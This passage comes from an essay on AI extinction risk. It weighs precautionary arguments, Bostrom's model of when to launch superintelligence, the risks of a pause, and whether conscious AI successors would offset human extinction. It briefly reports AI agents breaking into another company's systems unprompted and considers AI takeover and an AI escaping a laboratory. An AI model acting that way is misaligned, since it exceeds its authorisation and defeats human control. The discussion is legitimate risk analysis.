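*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* stresses that experts generally agree the risk from AI isn't zero. A nonzero risk isn't enough by itself to justify action, because there is also a nonzero chance that the mugger is telling the truth. A better standard might require a credible account of how the harm would happen, with some evidence for its main steps. The takeover argument probably meets that standard now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems without being told to, though the evidence for its later steps is much weaker. The harm in question could be extinction alone, or it could include a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone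 alive. Evidence that justifies safety tests may not justify a worldwide ban.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more generally that precautions have risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option. If a regulator approves a new drug, some patients may die of side effects. If it waits for more trials, others may die of the disease. A rule against taking any risk of serious harm rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks on only one side. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, but even this can support both developing and restricting advanced AI if the technology might prevent one catastrophe while causing another.

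### What might delay cost?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that not building superintelligence is dangerous too. Around 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If it goes well, he assumes that everyone will have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

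$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't treat this as a recommendation. We could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, so a second model looks for the best launch date. Waiting a year lowers the risk from AI, but it also means that about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. In this model, the best policy is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

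$$P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1400) and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, waiting another year when it is 19% would lower it by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die in that year and lose an 81% chance of a very long life, so the average loss would also be about two percentage points. A risk that starts at 50% would take about nine years to fall to that level, so the best wait would be about nine years. If the risk starts at 2%, in the model it is best to launch immediately at any of these rates.

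The results depend on a huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit in the first model would drop from 97% to 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he allows for this caution, and for people caring less about the distant future, the best launch date moves later, though the delays usually remain modest.

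The models also leave out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Suppose a year's delay means 62 million deaths, the number of people who die in a year, which is lower than the models assume. If we count only people now alive, and count every death equally, the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, a reduction of about six in a billion is enough. If each death during the delay counts as 20 ordinary lives, because the victims might have lived for centuries, the required reduction rises only to about one in eight million. Thorstad's objections would raise it further, but whether we count future people still makes more difference than anything in the models.

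In the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he set aside the analysis that includes future people and might never do it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would cite it as vague support for speeding up AI. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. Olle Häggström was not reassured. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

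A badly designed pause could also make a takeover more likely. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress might be explosive when it ended. A ban might need a worldwide system of surveillance, or become permanent by default. He suggests moving quickly until highly capable AI exists and then being ready to pause before releasing it widely, because researchers could test the actual system. That advice assumes the system stays under control during the tests. An AI that could escape from a laboratory might be too dangerous to build before researchers knew how to control it.

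Sunstein's objection is strongest against a permanent ban, which would give up every benefit of superintelligence, and against a reckless launch, which might kill everyone. It is much weaker against safety research, better monitoring and preparing for a short pause. The downsides of these measures are small compared with losing those benefits or everyone dying, and the measures are close to what Huemer supports.

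### A future without experience

The calculations so far assume that extinction is equally bad whatever replaces us. If AI systems took over and felt nothing, they could build cities and explore other galaxies, but none of it would be good or bad for them, and there might be nobody else left for whom anything mattered. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a society with astonishing technology but no conscious beings to a Disneyland without children.

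Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the likely outcome. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, they predict that a superintelligence would leave behind "a dead world with no one left to appreciate it". Even if an AI started out with some of the machinery of consciousness, they expect it to find more efficient ways to do the same work and discard that machinery, much as aeroplane designers dropped most of the details of a bird's body. An AI could be conscious without valuing consciousness, so it might not mind the loss.

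Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the successors might instead be conscious, care about one another and create magnificent art. That would be less tragic than a wasteland, but they would still regard the killing of every human as an atrocity. They suspect that some AI researchers worry too little about extinction because they assume that machines will inherit our capacity for joy.

The comfort this possibility offers depends on how likely it is and what kind of lives the machines would lead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the successors would be conscious and happy, and that their civilisation would then be half as valuable as ours. The expected loss from our extinction would fall by only 10%. If they were conscious and miserable, the result could be worse than an empty universe. Erik Hoel proposes that companies make AI that is less likely to be conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares would also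 prefer this because it would lower the risk of people enslaving or mistreating new beings that matter morally, but they don't expect it to change the overall danger much.

Someone who thinks that AI will never feel anything should lower her estimate of the probability of a takeover if she suspects that real goals or advanced planning require experience. But she should also raise her estimate of what humanity would lose, because if she is wrong about that requirement, the machines that take over will feel nothing and nobody will be left to enjoy the future.

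Many people would deny that happy machines could make up for human extinction. On a view that counts only the interests of people who already exist, the chief loss is 8.3 billion deaths, and new minds don't compensate anyone who died. Someone who thinks in terms of rights will say that killing a family is no less wrong if a happier family moves into their house. Others value humanity itself, including its languages, traditions and the projects each generation leaves to the next. To them, our extinction would be a terrible loss even if our successors were conscious, numerous and content.
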